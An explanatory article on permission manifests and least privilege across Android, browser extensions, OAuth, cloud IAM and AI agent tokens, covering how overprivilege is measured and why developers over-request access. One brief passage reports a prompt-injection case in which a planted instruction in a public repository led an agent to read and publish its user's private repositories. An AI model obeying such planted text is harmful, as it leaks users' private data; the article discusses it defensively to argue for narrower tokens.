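# Permission Manifests and Over-Requested Access, from Phone Apps to AI Plans

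## What a permission manifest is and how excess is measured

A permission manifest is a file or record that lists the access a program requests, such as access to a phone's camera, the pages a person opens in a browser, a mailbox, or a table in a company's database. A permission is authority to perform one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources. Phone apps and browser extensions include manifest files. Web applications that connect to someone's account at another service send a request that serves the same purpose, and administrators of cloud accounts write policies. In each case, someone decides in advance what a program may access, and may allow too much or too little. Since at least 2011, researchers have compared this stated access with what programs actually use, and they have often found that programs request more than they use.

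### Least privilege

The standard for judging a manifest is the principle of least privilege, which is older than manifests. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for shared computers. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege and need to be examined.

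One of their examples is an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for certain flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. If a caller posing as a detective fools the reservation agent, the caller still can't get the list, because the agent can't print it.

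An attacker who takes over a program, or tricks it into doing something its owner never wanted, gains all the access the program holds, including access the program never used. In its guide for Chrome extension developers, Google says one purpose of permissions is to limit the damage if malware compromises an extension.

Excess also burdens the people who answer prompts. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, point out that an app that requests more than it requires shows its users needless warnings. The effect of these warnings is less certain. Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur (2026), in *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, argue that Android's old all-or-nothing installation screen could lead users to grant everything without looking at the details. That is a plausible account of how people learn to accept prompts, but not a measured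 one. Au, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models*, thought that some users would instead balk at an app that asks for too much, but conceded that there was very little data. Both reactions probably occur, in different people. Either way, the warning becomes less informative, because a screen that lists eight permissions, three of them unused, gives a poorer idea of what the app will do than a screen that lists only the five it uses.

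Missing permissions tend to be noticed sooner than excess ones. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access by default, partly because people notice a wrong refusal quickly, whereas a wrong allowance may go unnoticed in normal use. CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions*, a guide for Android programmers, explains that an app can crash with a "SecurityException" when its code lacks a permission it needs. Listing a permission the app doesn't need causes no such crash.

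### What the declarations look like

An Android app carries a file called AndroidManifest.xml. If the app needs the camera, Google instructs the developer to include this line:

```
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.CAMERA"/>
```

A Chrome extension lists its permissions in a file called manifest.json. Google's sample contains the entry `"permissions": ["activeTab", "contextMenus", "storage"]`, which covers functions of the browser. A separate entry, `host_permissions`, covers the websites the extension may reach, using address patterns that can match one site or the whole web.

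OAuth is the standard behind the screens where people give one online service access to their account at another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) specifies its current version. The application requests one or more scopes, which are named bundles of access, in a short string. Appwrite, a software vendor, gives the example `openid profile games.read`. Google's *How user authorization works* describes what the account's owner sees, which is a dialog with the application's name, logo, privacy policy and requested scopes, and a choice to approve or cancel. A single scope can be very broad. In Google's list of scopes, the description of `cloud-platform` begins "See, edit, configure, and delete your Google Cloud data".

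Cloud providers use IAM policies (for identity and access management). Amazon's cloud division prints a short one in AWS's *How permissions and policies provide access management* (2025), of which this is the core:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "dynamodb:*",
"Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:us-east-2:123456789012:table/Books"
```

The asterisk stands for every action the DynamoDB database service offers, including deletion, and the last line limits those actions to one table called Books. AWS denies any action that no policy allows.

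| Declaration | Who writes it | Who approves it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android manifest | The app's developer | Android itself for low-risk permissions, the user for sensitive ones | The operating system |
| Extension manifest | The extension's developer | The user, at installation or later | The browser |
| OAuth scope request | The application's developer | The account's owner, on a consent screen | The service that holds the data |
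| IAM policy | An administrator of the cloud account | The administrator who attaches it to an account or program | The cloud provider, at each request |

Unlike the other manifests, an IAM policy grants access rather than requesting it, so there need not be a second party who could refuse. It is also harder to interpret than it looks, because several policies usually apply to one identity, and a denial in any of them overrides an approval in another. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives an example in which one statement allows all IAM actions whose names begin with Get or List, and another denies all those whose names end in Report. A request to get a report fails, even if someone later adds a policy that allows it. An auditor who counts only the approvals will therefore overstate what the identity can do.

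A permission manifest limits an app only if the system enforces it. Felt and colleagues traced how Android 2.2 enforced permissions. The app called a library running in its own process, the library relayed the call to a system process, and the system process checked whether the app held the permission. The check had to happen in the system process because an app could bypass the library and contact that process directly. For a few permissions, including internet access, the Linux kernel did the checking instead. Android had no central policy for these checks, so protection depended on its programmers having put one in each place that needed it.

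With OAuth, the application receives an access token after approval, which is a credential that records the granted scopes. The service that holds the data checks this token before responding.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. Operators can also require an agent to write a plan before it acts, with an access declaration that states what access each step needs. The declaration is a prediction, because no fixed code determines what the agent will do. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the same written instructions can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

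### Asking at installation and asking during use

An install-time permission takes effect when the user installs the program, while a runtime permission takes effect only if the user agrees when the running program asks for it. Android has used both for what it calls "dangerous" permissions, which guard private data or potentially harmful actions. According to the Android Open Source Project, users of version 5.1 and earlier granted these permissions when they installed or updated an app. They had to accept the developer's whole list or decline the app. Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved dangerous permissions to runtime, and users can now refuse one and allow the rest. Google's *Permissions on Android* explains that the system still grants low-risk permissions automatically.

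Installation prompts interrupt people only once, but, as Au and colleagues noted, they cover things the app may never do. Runtime prompts interrupt more often but come with some context. Google advises developers to ask as late as possible. For example, an audio messaging app should wait to request microphone access until the user has pressed the button to send a message.

Being able to refuse a permission is of little use if the program fails without it. BlackBerry phones let users deny individual permissions in 2011, but Au and colleagues found that developers generally had not written their apps to run with only some of the permissions they requested. Denying one could make an app malfunction, so the choice was in effect all or nothing. Google now tells Android developers to check for a permission before each use. Its OAuth guidance, *How to handle granular permissions*, gives the same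 warning for web applications, because account owners can approve only some of the requested scopes.

The switch to runtime prompts did not shorten the manifest, because developers still have to declare a permission there before the app can request it. But it did change the effect of declaring an unneeded permission. Previously, an app was granted every permission it declared as soon as it was installed. Now it isn't granted a dangerous permission that it declares but never requests, although an attacker who controlled the app could make it send the request.

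### Declared, granted, used and needed

There are four sets of access to distinguish. Declared access is what the program asks for in its manifest, and granted access is what the system allows. Used access is what the program exercises during a period of observation, called the observation window. Needed access is what the job requires. Overprivilege is declared or granted access beyond what the job needs. Under-declaration is when the manifest omits access the program can or does use.

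One manifest can request both too much and too little. In an invented example, an auditor logs a month's use of an Android app for delivery drivers. Drivers use the app to find addresses and photograph parcels. It needs the microphone to record a statement after an accident, but nobody has an accident that month. A marketing library bundled with the app reads the driver's contacts, which no delivery requires. The developer also forgot to request Bluetooth access, which the app needs to connect to the parcel scanner.

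| Permission | Declared | Used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | yes | yes | yes |
| Camera | yes | yes | yes |
| Location | yes | yes | yes |
| Notifications | yes | yes | yes |
| Contacts | yes | yes | no |
| Microphone | yes | no | yes |
| Calendar | yes | no | no |
| Text messages | yes | no | no |
| Bluetooth | no | no | yes |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **6** |

The overprivilege is contacts, calendar and text messages. The under-declaration is Bluetooth, which Android will block the first time a driver tries to pair the scanner. On a platform without enforcement, the app would use Bluetooth anyway, and the gap would appear only in a log. If a driver refuses the calendar prompt, the granted set on that phone falls to seven permissions, while the declared set stays at eight.

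The auditor cannot see the last column. The log shows that the microphone, calendar and text message permissions were declared but not used. Three is the correct number of excess permissions, but the list is wrong, because removing all three would break the accident report and leave the unneeded access to contacts in place.

Nearly every published figure treats "unused" access as "unneeded", which is a problem because some access is for rare events. Cybr, a site that trains cloud engineers, makes an exception for emergency resources that have gone unused because there has been no emergency. Testing can also miss access that a program does use, since a tester who runs the program cannot exercise every path through it.

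An app or person can also use a permission without needing it. According to Google, an app can take photos without declaring any permission, so an app that uses the camera permission may not need it. AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* describes a developer who used to be a security engineer and still belongs to the security team's group. If he had kept opening that team's data out of habit, AWS's last-accessed data, the record of when an identity last used a service or action, would show use even though his current job didn't require it. Need depends on the job, which access logs don't record. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* presents last-accessed data as a help in finding permissions to remove, which is about as far as it should be relied on.

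### Two ways to count excess

Published figures for overprivilege mix two measures. One is the share of programs that have at least one unneeded permission. The other, often used for cloud accounts, is the share of all granted permissions that go unused. The two shares could differ greatly even if unused and unneeded meant the same thing.

Excess can be measured as the share of programs with unused permissions or as the share of permissions that go unused, and the two can differ widely. Suppose two programs each hold 5 permissions and use all 5, while a third holds 290 and uses 5, which is plausible for a cloud account with wildcards in its policies. One program in three has excess, so the share of programs is 33%. Together the three hold 300 permissions and use 15, so 285 go unused and the share of permissions is 95%. A group of 300 programs in the same proportions would give the same percentages.

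The share of overprivileged programs can also be much larger than the share of unused permissions. If 20 programs hold 20 permissions each, and 19 of the programs have one unused permission, then 95% of programs are overprivileged but just under 5% of permissions (19 of 400) go unused. The method of averaging matters too. In the trio, the programs' unused shares are 0%, 0% and about 98%, for a mean of 33%. Two analysts could both report "the unused share of permissions" for the same three programs and differ by 62 points, if one averaged the programs' shares and the other pooled all the permissions.

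The share of programs better shows how common the mistake is, which an app store owner would want to know. The share of permissions better indicates what an attacker could gain, but only roughly, because it counts the right to delete a database the same as the right to read its name. The best-known early figure, Felt and colleagues' finding that about a third of 940 Android apps were overprivileged, is a share of programs. More than half of the overprivileged apps had only one extra permission, so the share of declared permissions that were unnecessary was probably much smaller.

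## Why developers and administrators ask for more access than they use

The two main explanations for overprivilege are that developers request the wrong permissions by mistake and that they benefit from holding more access than the job requires. Better documentation and tools can correct mistakes, but they won't make developers give up access that earns them money. Some excess is also unavoidable, because a permission can cover more than any one app needs.

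Some requests are almost certainly mistakes, because they gain the developer nothing. *Curbing Android Permission Creep*, by Vidas, Christin and Cranor, found that more than 4% of 34,000 free Android apps from March 2011 listed the same permission more than once. In Felt and colleagues' sample, 9% of overprivileged apps requested unneeded permissions that Android reserves for the phone's own software and silently refuses to ordinary apps. Five of 900 apps requested ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES, a nonexistent permission that Android's documentation listed as required.

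### The catalogue of errors

Felt and colleagues looked for causes in 40 apps they reviewed by hand and 795 they analysed automatically. One common error was to request access for work that another app does. An Android app can ask another app to do something by sending it a message called an intent. An app that needs a photo, for example, can open the phone's camera app, and then only the camera app needs the camera permission. Of the apps with an unneeded CAMERA permission, 81% opened the camera app this way. Similarly, 82% of those with an unneeded INTERNET permission opened a web address in the browser, and 44% of those with an unneeded CALL_PHONE permission opened the phone's dialler.

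Similar names also misled developers. ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE and ACCESS_WIFI_STATE cover different functions, but developers often requested both when they needed only one. Of the apps with an unneeded Wi-Fi permission, 71% needed the network permission. Of the apps with an unneeded network permission, 32% needed the Wi-Fi one. The network permission is very common, so some of this overlap would occur by chance.

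Other developers requested a permission that applied to a related function. An app needs WRITE_SETTINGS to change certain phone settings but not to read them, and two of the 40 hand-reviewed apps requested it although they only read settings. Another app requested ACCESS_WIFI_STATE to receive a notice that Android sends to any app that asks for it. In May 2011, the third Google result for that notice wrongly said that the permission was necessary, so the developer may have copied the error.

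Some permissions were out of date. Among overprivileged apps, 8% requested one of two location permissions that Android had retired in 2008. All but one of these apps declared that they required a newer version of Android, so support for old phones could explain only one app's request. Another 5% requested ACCESS_MOCK_LOCATION, which developers typically use only for testing. Every app that included it unnecessarily also requested a real location permission, which suggests that the developer had tested a location feature and forgotten to remove the test permission.

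Felt and colleagues inferred these causes from the apps' code, without asking the developers. If unfamiliarity is to blame, developers should make fewer errors with the permissions they use most. Stevens, Ganz and colleagues tested this in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps* (2013), using 10,300 free apps, of which 39% were overprivileged. Their results fit the prediction: INTERNET was unnecessary in 193 of 9,789 requests (2%), and CAMERA in 260 of 1,244 (21%). Across 94 permissions, a permission with ten times as many requests as another had only about four times as many unnecessary ones. Practice may explain this, but INTERNET requests may also be hard to get wrong because nearly every app connects to the internet.

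Stevens and colleagues expected developers to make more errors with permissions that guard the same parts of Android as many others, because an unsure developer might request all of them. They found no significant correlation between this overlap and over-requesting, though developers do sometimes confuse overlapping permissions.

### What the documentation leaves out

Android's documentation gave developers good reason to be unsure which permissions their apps needed. Felt and colleagues found that 1,259 of Android 2.2's methods, the functions that an app's code can call, checked for a permission. The documentation stated the requirement for only 78 of them, and for 6 of those it disagreed with what Android did in tests. About a third of the 1,259 were internal interfaces that Google intended for its own apps and Android itself. Even without those, methods that checked for a permission outnumbered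 the documented ones by roughly ten to one.

Google has since introduced a standard marker that programmers can attach to a method to state which permission it requires. In *Bamboo*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find methods that require permissions and counted how many carried the marker.

| Android version | Methods found to require a permission | Marked in the source code | Marked on the documentation website |
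|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,552 | 65 | 13 |
| 10 | 4,576 | 698 | 57 |
| 15 | 3,265 | 1,076 | 165 |

Coverage in the source code rose from 2% of these methods in Android 7 to 33% in Android 15. On the website it has reached only 5%, but developers can learn more there than that figure suggests, because some pages give the permission in ordinary prose. For the same reason, the 165 methods aren't directly comparable with the 78 from 2011.

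Oishwee, Stakhanova and Codabux (2023), in *Investigating Software Developers' Challenges for Android Permissions in Stack Overflow*, studied 3,327 questions from the programming help site. Nearly a third of the questions had no answer. Most of the questions concerned permissions that Google had officially documented and had not reclassified between versions. They blame poor documentation, but these permissions may also attract the most questions because most apps use them, even if Google explained them well.

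### Why adding is safer than omitting

A developer who is unsure whether an app needs a permission has reason to add it, because a missing permission can crash the app and an extra one does not. Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) interviewed 19 app developers for *Stuck in the Permissions With You*. Some said they couldn't tell which of several similar permissions a feature needed, so they included them all to prevent crashes. Some also copied code from the internet or reused their own, and the group rarely removed permissions.

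Users could in principle discourage developers from requesting extra permissions. CommonsWare's *Suppressing Android Permissions* (2011) quotes the view that complaints and uninstalls give developers a powerful incentive to ask for less. The example is the game Angry Birds, whose developer, Rovio, added a text-message permission and withdrew it after loud complaints. According to Vidas and colleagues, Rovio wanted the permission so that players could pay for purchases by text message. The complaints therefore stopped a permission that had a use, and they depended on the app being famous and the request being alarming.

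Most apps probably faced less scrutiny. Egelman (2012) reports that 17.5% of people in an online survey said they looked at permissions when installing an app, and that 17% of people in a laboratory experiment did look. Tahaei and colleagues later surveyed 309 British smartphone users, and 66% agreed that they would think twice about an app that requested too many permissions. The laboratory result is the better guide to behaviour, although it predates runtime prompts, which are harder to miss.

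Android's old update rule gave developers another reason to ask for too much. Updates normally installed automatically, but an update that requested a new dangerous permission had to wait for the user's approval. Suppose a developer planned to add a camera feature in version 3. If the app first requested camera access then, some users would decline or ignore the update, and the developer would have to support both the old and new versions. Requesting access in version 1 would avoid this, because users would accept it along with the other permissions and version 3 would install without a prompt.

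Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, say that most developers requested permissions for future features, but they don't measure this. The habit is hard to detect in a single version of an app, because a permission requested for a future feature looks the same as one requested by mistake. An auditor would have to follow the app through later versions to see whether it ever used the permission. Google later weakened the incentive to request permissions early. Threatpost describes a change that let automatic updates add a permission without a new prompt if the user had already accepted another in the same group.

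### The developers who put off Android 6

The best evidence of deliberate over-requesting comes from the move to Android 6, which let users refuse individual permissions. Google gave developers about three years to adapt. In the meantime, an app built for an older version kept its all-or-nothing permission list, even on an Android 6 phone.

For *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019), Mayya and Viswanathan installed 13,599 popular apps on simulated phones and updated them monthly from April 2016 to March 2018, recording when each one switched. They grouped apps with similar purposes and classed a dangerous permission as essential if more than 75% of the group requested it. Location, for example, would be essential for a navigation app, but the phone log would not.

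Apps with more non-essential permissions, relative to their low-risk ones, tended to switch to Android 6 later. Essential permissions made no significant difference. Developers therefore probably did not delay merely to avoid the work of adding runtime prompts, since essential permissions need prompts too. Apps that were slow to adopt Android 6 had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which kept the all-or-nothing screen. Mayya and Viswanathan then matched 2,628 apps that had switched with 2,628 that had not. Switching reduced the number of non-essential permissions by about 6% and left the number of essential ones unchanged.

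The average app requested 3.46 dangerous permissions, and the 75% rule classed 2.71 of them as non-essential. That label is loose, because many of these permissions must have served features that competitors didn't offer. Non-essential permissions also aren't necessarily unused. The study is good evidence that some developers wanted to keep access that users might refuse, but it doesn't explain why an app would hold a permission it never uses.

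The published version, Mayya and Viswanathan's *Delaying Informed Consent* (2025), reports that delaying the switch from the old list hurt apps' downloads and user ratings. Apps that showed advertising and requested excess permissions were more likely to delay, which is consistent with developers giving up popularity in exchange for data. NYU Stern's summary of the research, *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, attributes the losses partly to lower visibility in the app store and partly to users noticing that they couldn't refuse permissions.

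The developers Tahaei and colleagues interviewed gave a more innocent explanation, all saying they added permissions mainly for the app's features. But people are unlikely to tell a researcher that they collect data they don't need, so interviews reveal confusion better than motives. Even so, a few developers said they had worked out users' locations from their IP addresses instead of requesting the location permission, and one had misused contact data from a personal app.

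### Permissions that come with libraries

Developers can also end up with permissions they never chose. Most apps include libraries, which are packages of other people's code for tasks such as showing advertisements or processing payments. Taylor (2017) explains that Android doesn't separate an app's privileges from those of its libraries. A library can use every permission the app holds, and the developer sometimes has to declare additional permissions because a library requires them.

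Build tools can automatically merge a library's permissions into the app's manifest. One developer told Tahaei and colleagues that Google Play had shown a warning about unfamiliar permissions when they uploaded an app: "I have never put these permissions inside the app." The permissions had come from a library. The developer added commands to remove them and the library still worked, so they were unnecessary, at least in that app. Other developers complained instead that they had to find out which permissions a library needed and declare them by hand.

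Third-party libraries make it harder to tell whether an app requests too much access by mistake or because someone benefits from it. A developer may choose an advertising library for the income without knowing what data it collects, while the company that wrote the library benefits from broad access.

### What the small excess per app implies

Felt and colleagues found that 56% of the overprivileged apps in their main analysis had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. They conclude that developers were trying to request the right permissions and sometimes failing. This inference is reasonable for unused permissions, because Android 2.2 had 134 permissions and few users looked at the list, so a developer who wanted spare access for its own sake could easily have taken more.

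An app can't collect data through a permission it never uses, so a count of unused permissions misses most deliberate over-collection. Vidas and colleagues explicitly treat any permission an app uses as legitimate, even if the app is a battery monitor that reads the user's location. An app with few unused permissions may therefore still collect a great deal of unnecessary data. Its developer may also have asked early to avoid an update prompt, since a planned feature may need only one permission.

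The inference does not extend to cloud accounts either. A phone developer lists permissions one by one, whereas a cloud administrator can allow every action in a service with an asterisk. Administrators may also copy a role, which is a set of permissions that a program or person can take on. If a new program needs to read one database, the quickest solution may be to give it the role of an existing program that reads that database and also deletes files in another. The new program works, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the permissions it doesn't need.

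Removing the excess access later is riskier for an administrator than leaving it. The administrator may not know whether a job that runs once a year depends on it, and if that job fails, the person who removed the access is likely to get the blame. If the removal limits the damage from a future attack, nobody may notice. These explanations are plausible because of how cloud accounts work, but they have less direct support than the explanations for phone apps, which rest on code analysis and interviews.

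## Choosing how finely permissions are divided

A developer who requests only the permissions a program needs can still get too much access, because each platform offers a fixed set of permissions, and the smallest one that covers a job may also cover much else. A check for unused permissions doesn't detect this structural excess, because the program does use the permission. Android's INTERNET permission, for example, lets an app contact any server. A weather app that contacts a single forecasting service counts as using the permission, just as a web browser does.

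### Counting what one token allows

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, where people can file bug reports and requests, known as issues. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarise the open issues in one repository. The agent reaches GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. The server authenticates to GitHub with a personal access token, a credential the user creates.

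*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses this task as its main example. The task needs two read-only tools in one repository, but a "classic" token with the `repo` scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. GitHub's (2026) published tool list for its server shows why the access is so broad: the tool that lists issues and the tool that deletes files both require the `repo` scope.

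One way to measure the excess is to count pairs of an operation and a resource, here a tool and a repository. If the user has 50 repositories, the classic token allows about 2,000 pairs, and the task needs two. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which cover only the repositories the user selects and have separate permissions for issues, code and other data.

| Token | Tools it opens | Repositories | Pairs | Pairs that can write |
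|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, `repo` scope | about 40 | 50 | about 2,000 | 800 |
| Fine-grained, read everything in one repository | about 24 | 1 | about 24 | 0 |
| Fine-grained, read issues in one repository | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

These counts are rough. They leave out other people's public repositories, which anyone can read. A few tools, such as user search, don't act on any particular repository, and others combine several operations. The tool for reading pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, combines nine. Even the narrowest token leaves three pairs the task doesn't need, but they only allow searching issues, fetching a label and listing issue types.

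The difference between the first and last rows matters in an attack. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this.

The user can also restrict the server, which has a read-only mode and accepts a list of permitted tools. Permitting only the two necessary tools would cut the 2,000 pairs to 100, but those 100 would still span all 50 repositories. The token would keep the same permissions as before, so anyone who stole it could bypass the server's restrictions.

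An auditor can't rely on the list of tools the agent sees, either. GitHub (2026) explained in a January announcement that the server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, the server shows all the tools, and GitHub refuses calls the token doesn't permit. So the narrowest token in the table would appear to open at least as many tools as the classic one.

The classic token had one scope and used it, so an audit that counted scopes would put its unused share at 0%, while counting pairs puts it at 99.9%. Measured excess therefore depends on how finely the platform divides its permissions. If a platform splits one permission into ten and an app uses only one of them, the app's measured excess rises even though the app can do nothing new. Percentages from Android, which had 134 permissions in Felt and colleagues' study, are therefore not directly comparable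 with percentages from cloud platforms that have thousands.

### Excess in smart home apps

The best measurements of structural excess come from SmartThings, a Samsung platform whose apps control door locks, lights and alarms. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) analysed the source code of 499 apps. The platform had 64 permissions, called capabilities. Each covered a set of commands an app could send to a device and attributes it could read, such as whether a door was locked.

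At least 276 of the apps (55%) did not use all the commands and attributes in the capabilities they requested. One of these apps locked doors automatically and needed only the lock command, but the capability it requested also included unlock.

The platform also gave an app every capability of any device the user chose for it, including capabilities the app hadn't requested. This gave 213 apps (43%) capabilities they didn't use. The true number may be higher, because Fernandes and colleagues assumed that each user owned the compatible devices with the fewest capabilities.

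Developers could not have avoided the second kind of excess, and Fernandes and colleagues also attribute most of the first kind to the platform's design. The study subtracted the commands and attributes each app used from those it requested, so the 55% may include some apps whose developers requested a capability they didn't need at all. The study therefore doesn't show how often developers asked for too much. Its figures also aren't comparable with Felt and colleagues' result for Android, which counts whole permissions.

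To show the danger, the researchers wrote an app that monitored batteries and requested only the battery capability. If a user let it check a door lock's battery, it could also read the lock's messages, including new PIN codes, and send them to an attacker by text message. They then surveyed 22 SmartThings users about such an app. Twenty would have let it monitor the door lock, and only three realised that it could send out the door codes. The sample was small, but the participants were enthusiasts, who probably understood the platform better than most users.

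Some developers had come to rely on the excess access. In 68 apps (14%), the code used commands or attributes from capabilities the app had never requested. One app, which woke people by slowly brightening the lights, also changed the lights' colour if it could. These apps worked because the platform didn't enforce their declarations. If Samsung had started enforcing them, it would have broken features that people used, which is a reason to divide permissions well from the start.

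Platforms don't necessarily split coarse permissions into finer ones as they grow. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) compared Android versions from April 2009 to December 2011. The number of permissions rose from 103 to 165, but the new ones mostly covered new functions, such as short-range radio, and most were available only to phone manufacturers. Wei and colleagues found only one possible split. Google removed READ_OWNER_DATA and later added READ_PROFILE and READ_SOCIAL_STREAM, though nothing indicated that it had designed them as replacements. The study covers only Android's early years, and Google has since split some permissions. Android 13, for example, has separate ones for reading images, video and audio.

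### The case against fine permissions

Finer permissions give developers more names to learn and more chances to choose the wrong one. Felt and colleagues found that developers confused Android's network and Wi-Fi permissions, a mistake that a single combined permission would have prevented. Developers can also undo a division by requesting both permissions. Android has separate permissions for approximate and precise location, but Wei and colleagues tabulated histories of apps' location requests and found that in half of them the app ended up with both.

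Fine permissions also create more work for users. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the token for summarising issues is useless for the user's next task, fixing a failing build, because that requires writing code. The task after that may involve another repository. The user must keep creating tokens, approve each extension the agent requests, or give up and create a broad token. Approval may not provide much protection. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything is likely to approve a bad request too.

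Fernandes and colleagues found both extremes among other smart home platforms. Apple's HomeKit gave an app access to either all the devices in a home or none. AllJoyn, a system from an industry alliance, allowed separate rules for each interface of a device, but users had to set these up when they installed an app. The researchers considered this a barrier for ordinary users.

Cloud platforms divide permissions most finely. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) counts more than 40,000 permissions across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. No administrator can know them all, which makes wildcards tempting, since a single asterisk can match many permission names at once. But a wildcard can make the access granted coarse again, and the person who writes it may not know what it covers. It can also match actions that the provider adds later, so access can grow without anyone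 editing the policy.

*Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (Parisel, 2025) studies how far wildcards can reach in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The name of an Azure action starts with a resource provider, which is roughly a service, and ends with a verb. For example, `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/start/action` starts a virtual machine. Customers who define their own roles can put an asterisk in the middle of a name as a wildcard. An administrator might write `Microsoft.Aut*s/delete` to let a program delete certificates from the Automation service, but the pattern also matches an action in the Authorization service that deletes administrators.

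Parisel wrote a program that lists every action a pattern matches, and used it to search for the patterns with the widest reach. The search covered all 15,481 actions in Azure's catalogue in June 2025 and went through these steps for each one:

1. Replace random parts of the action's name with an asterisk to create 50 patterns, excluding obviously broad ones such as `Microsoft.*`.
2. List the actions that each pattern matches and find the two that are furthest apart in Azure's naming hierarchy.
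3. Keep the half of the patterns with the widest reach and create new ones by shifting the start or end of the part that the asterisk replaces.
4. Repeat for 50 generations.

According to the paper's abstract, the search found a pattern that reached more than one resource provider for about 39% of actions; the conclusion gives about 50%. Both figures describe the worst patterns a search could find, whereas an administrator usually tries to match a particular group of actions. Parisel did not examine the roles customers had actually written. The method also measures the distance between names rather than the damage an action could do, so some of the matches are fairly harmless. The study shows that a wildcard that looks specific can reach an unrelated service, but not how often this happens. Large catalogues seem likely to cause administrators to use wildcards, but this is also unproven.

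### Designs that avoid the trade-off

Platforms can offer narrow access without thousands of permission names by letting people specify the operation and the resource separately. In the GitHub example, naming every pair of operation and repository would take 2,000 names. Listing the 40 operations and 50 repositories separately takes only 90, and the user already knows the repository names. Fine-grained tokens work roughly this way, as does the AWS policy that limits database actions to the Books table. Companies can do the same for software they run on GitHub. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App, a type of integration with its own identity, can obtain tokens for named repositories and permissions.

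This approach still grants some unneeded access if one list of operations applies to every resource in the grant. Suppose an agent must read repositories A and B but write only to A. A single token that covers both repositories and allows reading and writing would also let the agent write to B. The user needs two tokens, or a policy with two statements.

Another solution is to let the user grant access to an item by selecting it. When a person clicks a website's upload button, the browser displays their files, and the site receives only the one they pick. Photo pickers on phones work the same way. The app doesn't need permission to read the whole photo library, and the user makes only the choice they would have made anyway. Fernandes and colleagues discuss a related idea, user-driven access control, under which a remote-control app could operate a door lock only in response to the user's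 actions.

Pickers don't suit programs that work while the user is away. A backup app needs every photo, including those the user hasn't taken yet, and an app that locks the door at midnight can't wait for the user to tap something. A picker must also limit what the program can do with the chosen item. SmartThings users chose a specific device for each app, but the battery monitor could steal PIN codes because choosing the lock gave it access to all the lock's functions.

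Where a picker won't work, platforms can group operations by the harm they could cause. Fernandes and colleagues recommend this because operations that seem to belong together can carry very different risks, as when turning an oven off may spoil dinner but turning it on could start a fire. They acknowledge that risk is hard to estimate because it also depends on the device, since switching off an alarm is more serious than switching off a light bulb. AWS already groups actions roughly this way, labeling each one List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. But the Read label covers both a public notice and a private medical file, so the platform still needs to let people limit access to particular resources.

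### A rule for judging a vocabulary

A reviewer can judge a platform's permissions by writing the smallest possible grant for each of the platform's most common jobs and listing everything else the grant allows. If the extra access could cause more serious harm than the job's own access, or reach private data the job doesn't involve, the platform should split the permission or let people limit it to particular resources. Otherwise, the permission can stay as it is.

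The SmartThings lock capability fails this test because an app that only needs to lock doors can also unlock them. GitHub's `repo` scope fails because a program that only needs to summarise issues can also delete files and read private code. Permission to read the issues of one repository passes, even though it gives access to five tools when the job needs two. Splitting it further would give users more names to learn and add almost no protection.

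The narrow grant must also be practical to write. If administrators have to find 30 action names to avoid typing one asterisk, many will type the asterisk, so the platform should provide a ready-made group of those actions.

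## Finding unused permissions by reading and running the program

An auditor can look for unused permissions by reading a program's code (static analysis) or by running the program and recording what it does (dynamic analysis). Static analysis tends to overstate use because it counts code that never runs, while dynamic analysis tends to understate it because no test reaches every feature. Researchers have developed both methods furthest for Android, whose source code they can study alongside the apps.

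### How Stowaway read an app

The finding that about a third of Android apps were overprivileged came from Stowaway, a tool by Felt and colleagues. It relied on a permission map, which is a table saying which permission each call to the platform requires. The method has four steps:

1. Build the permission map.
2. List the platform calls in the app's code.
3. Look up the permissions that these calls require.
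4. Subtract those permissions from the ones in the manifest, and flag any that remain.

The first step was hard because Android's documentation covered so few methods. Felt and colleagues changed Android 2.2 so that it logged every permission check, then ran the platform's methods to see which checks each one triggered. They began with Randoop, a program that generates tests by feeding the results of some methods into others. It ran 60% of the 16,732 methods without an error. Many of the rest needed specific inputs or had to run in a particular order, so the researchers wrote a second test generator whose tests they could edit by hand, which brought the total to 85%. To confirm that a method needed a permission, they checked that it failed without the permission and worked with it.

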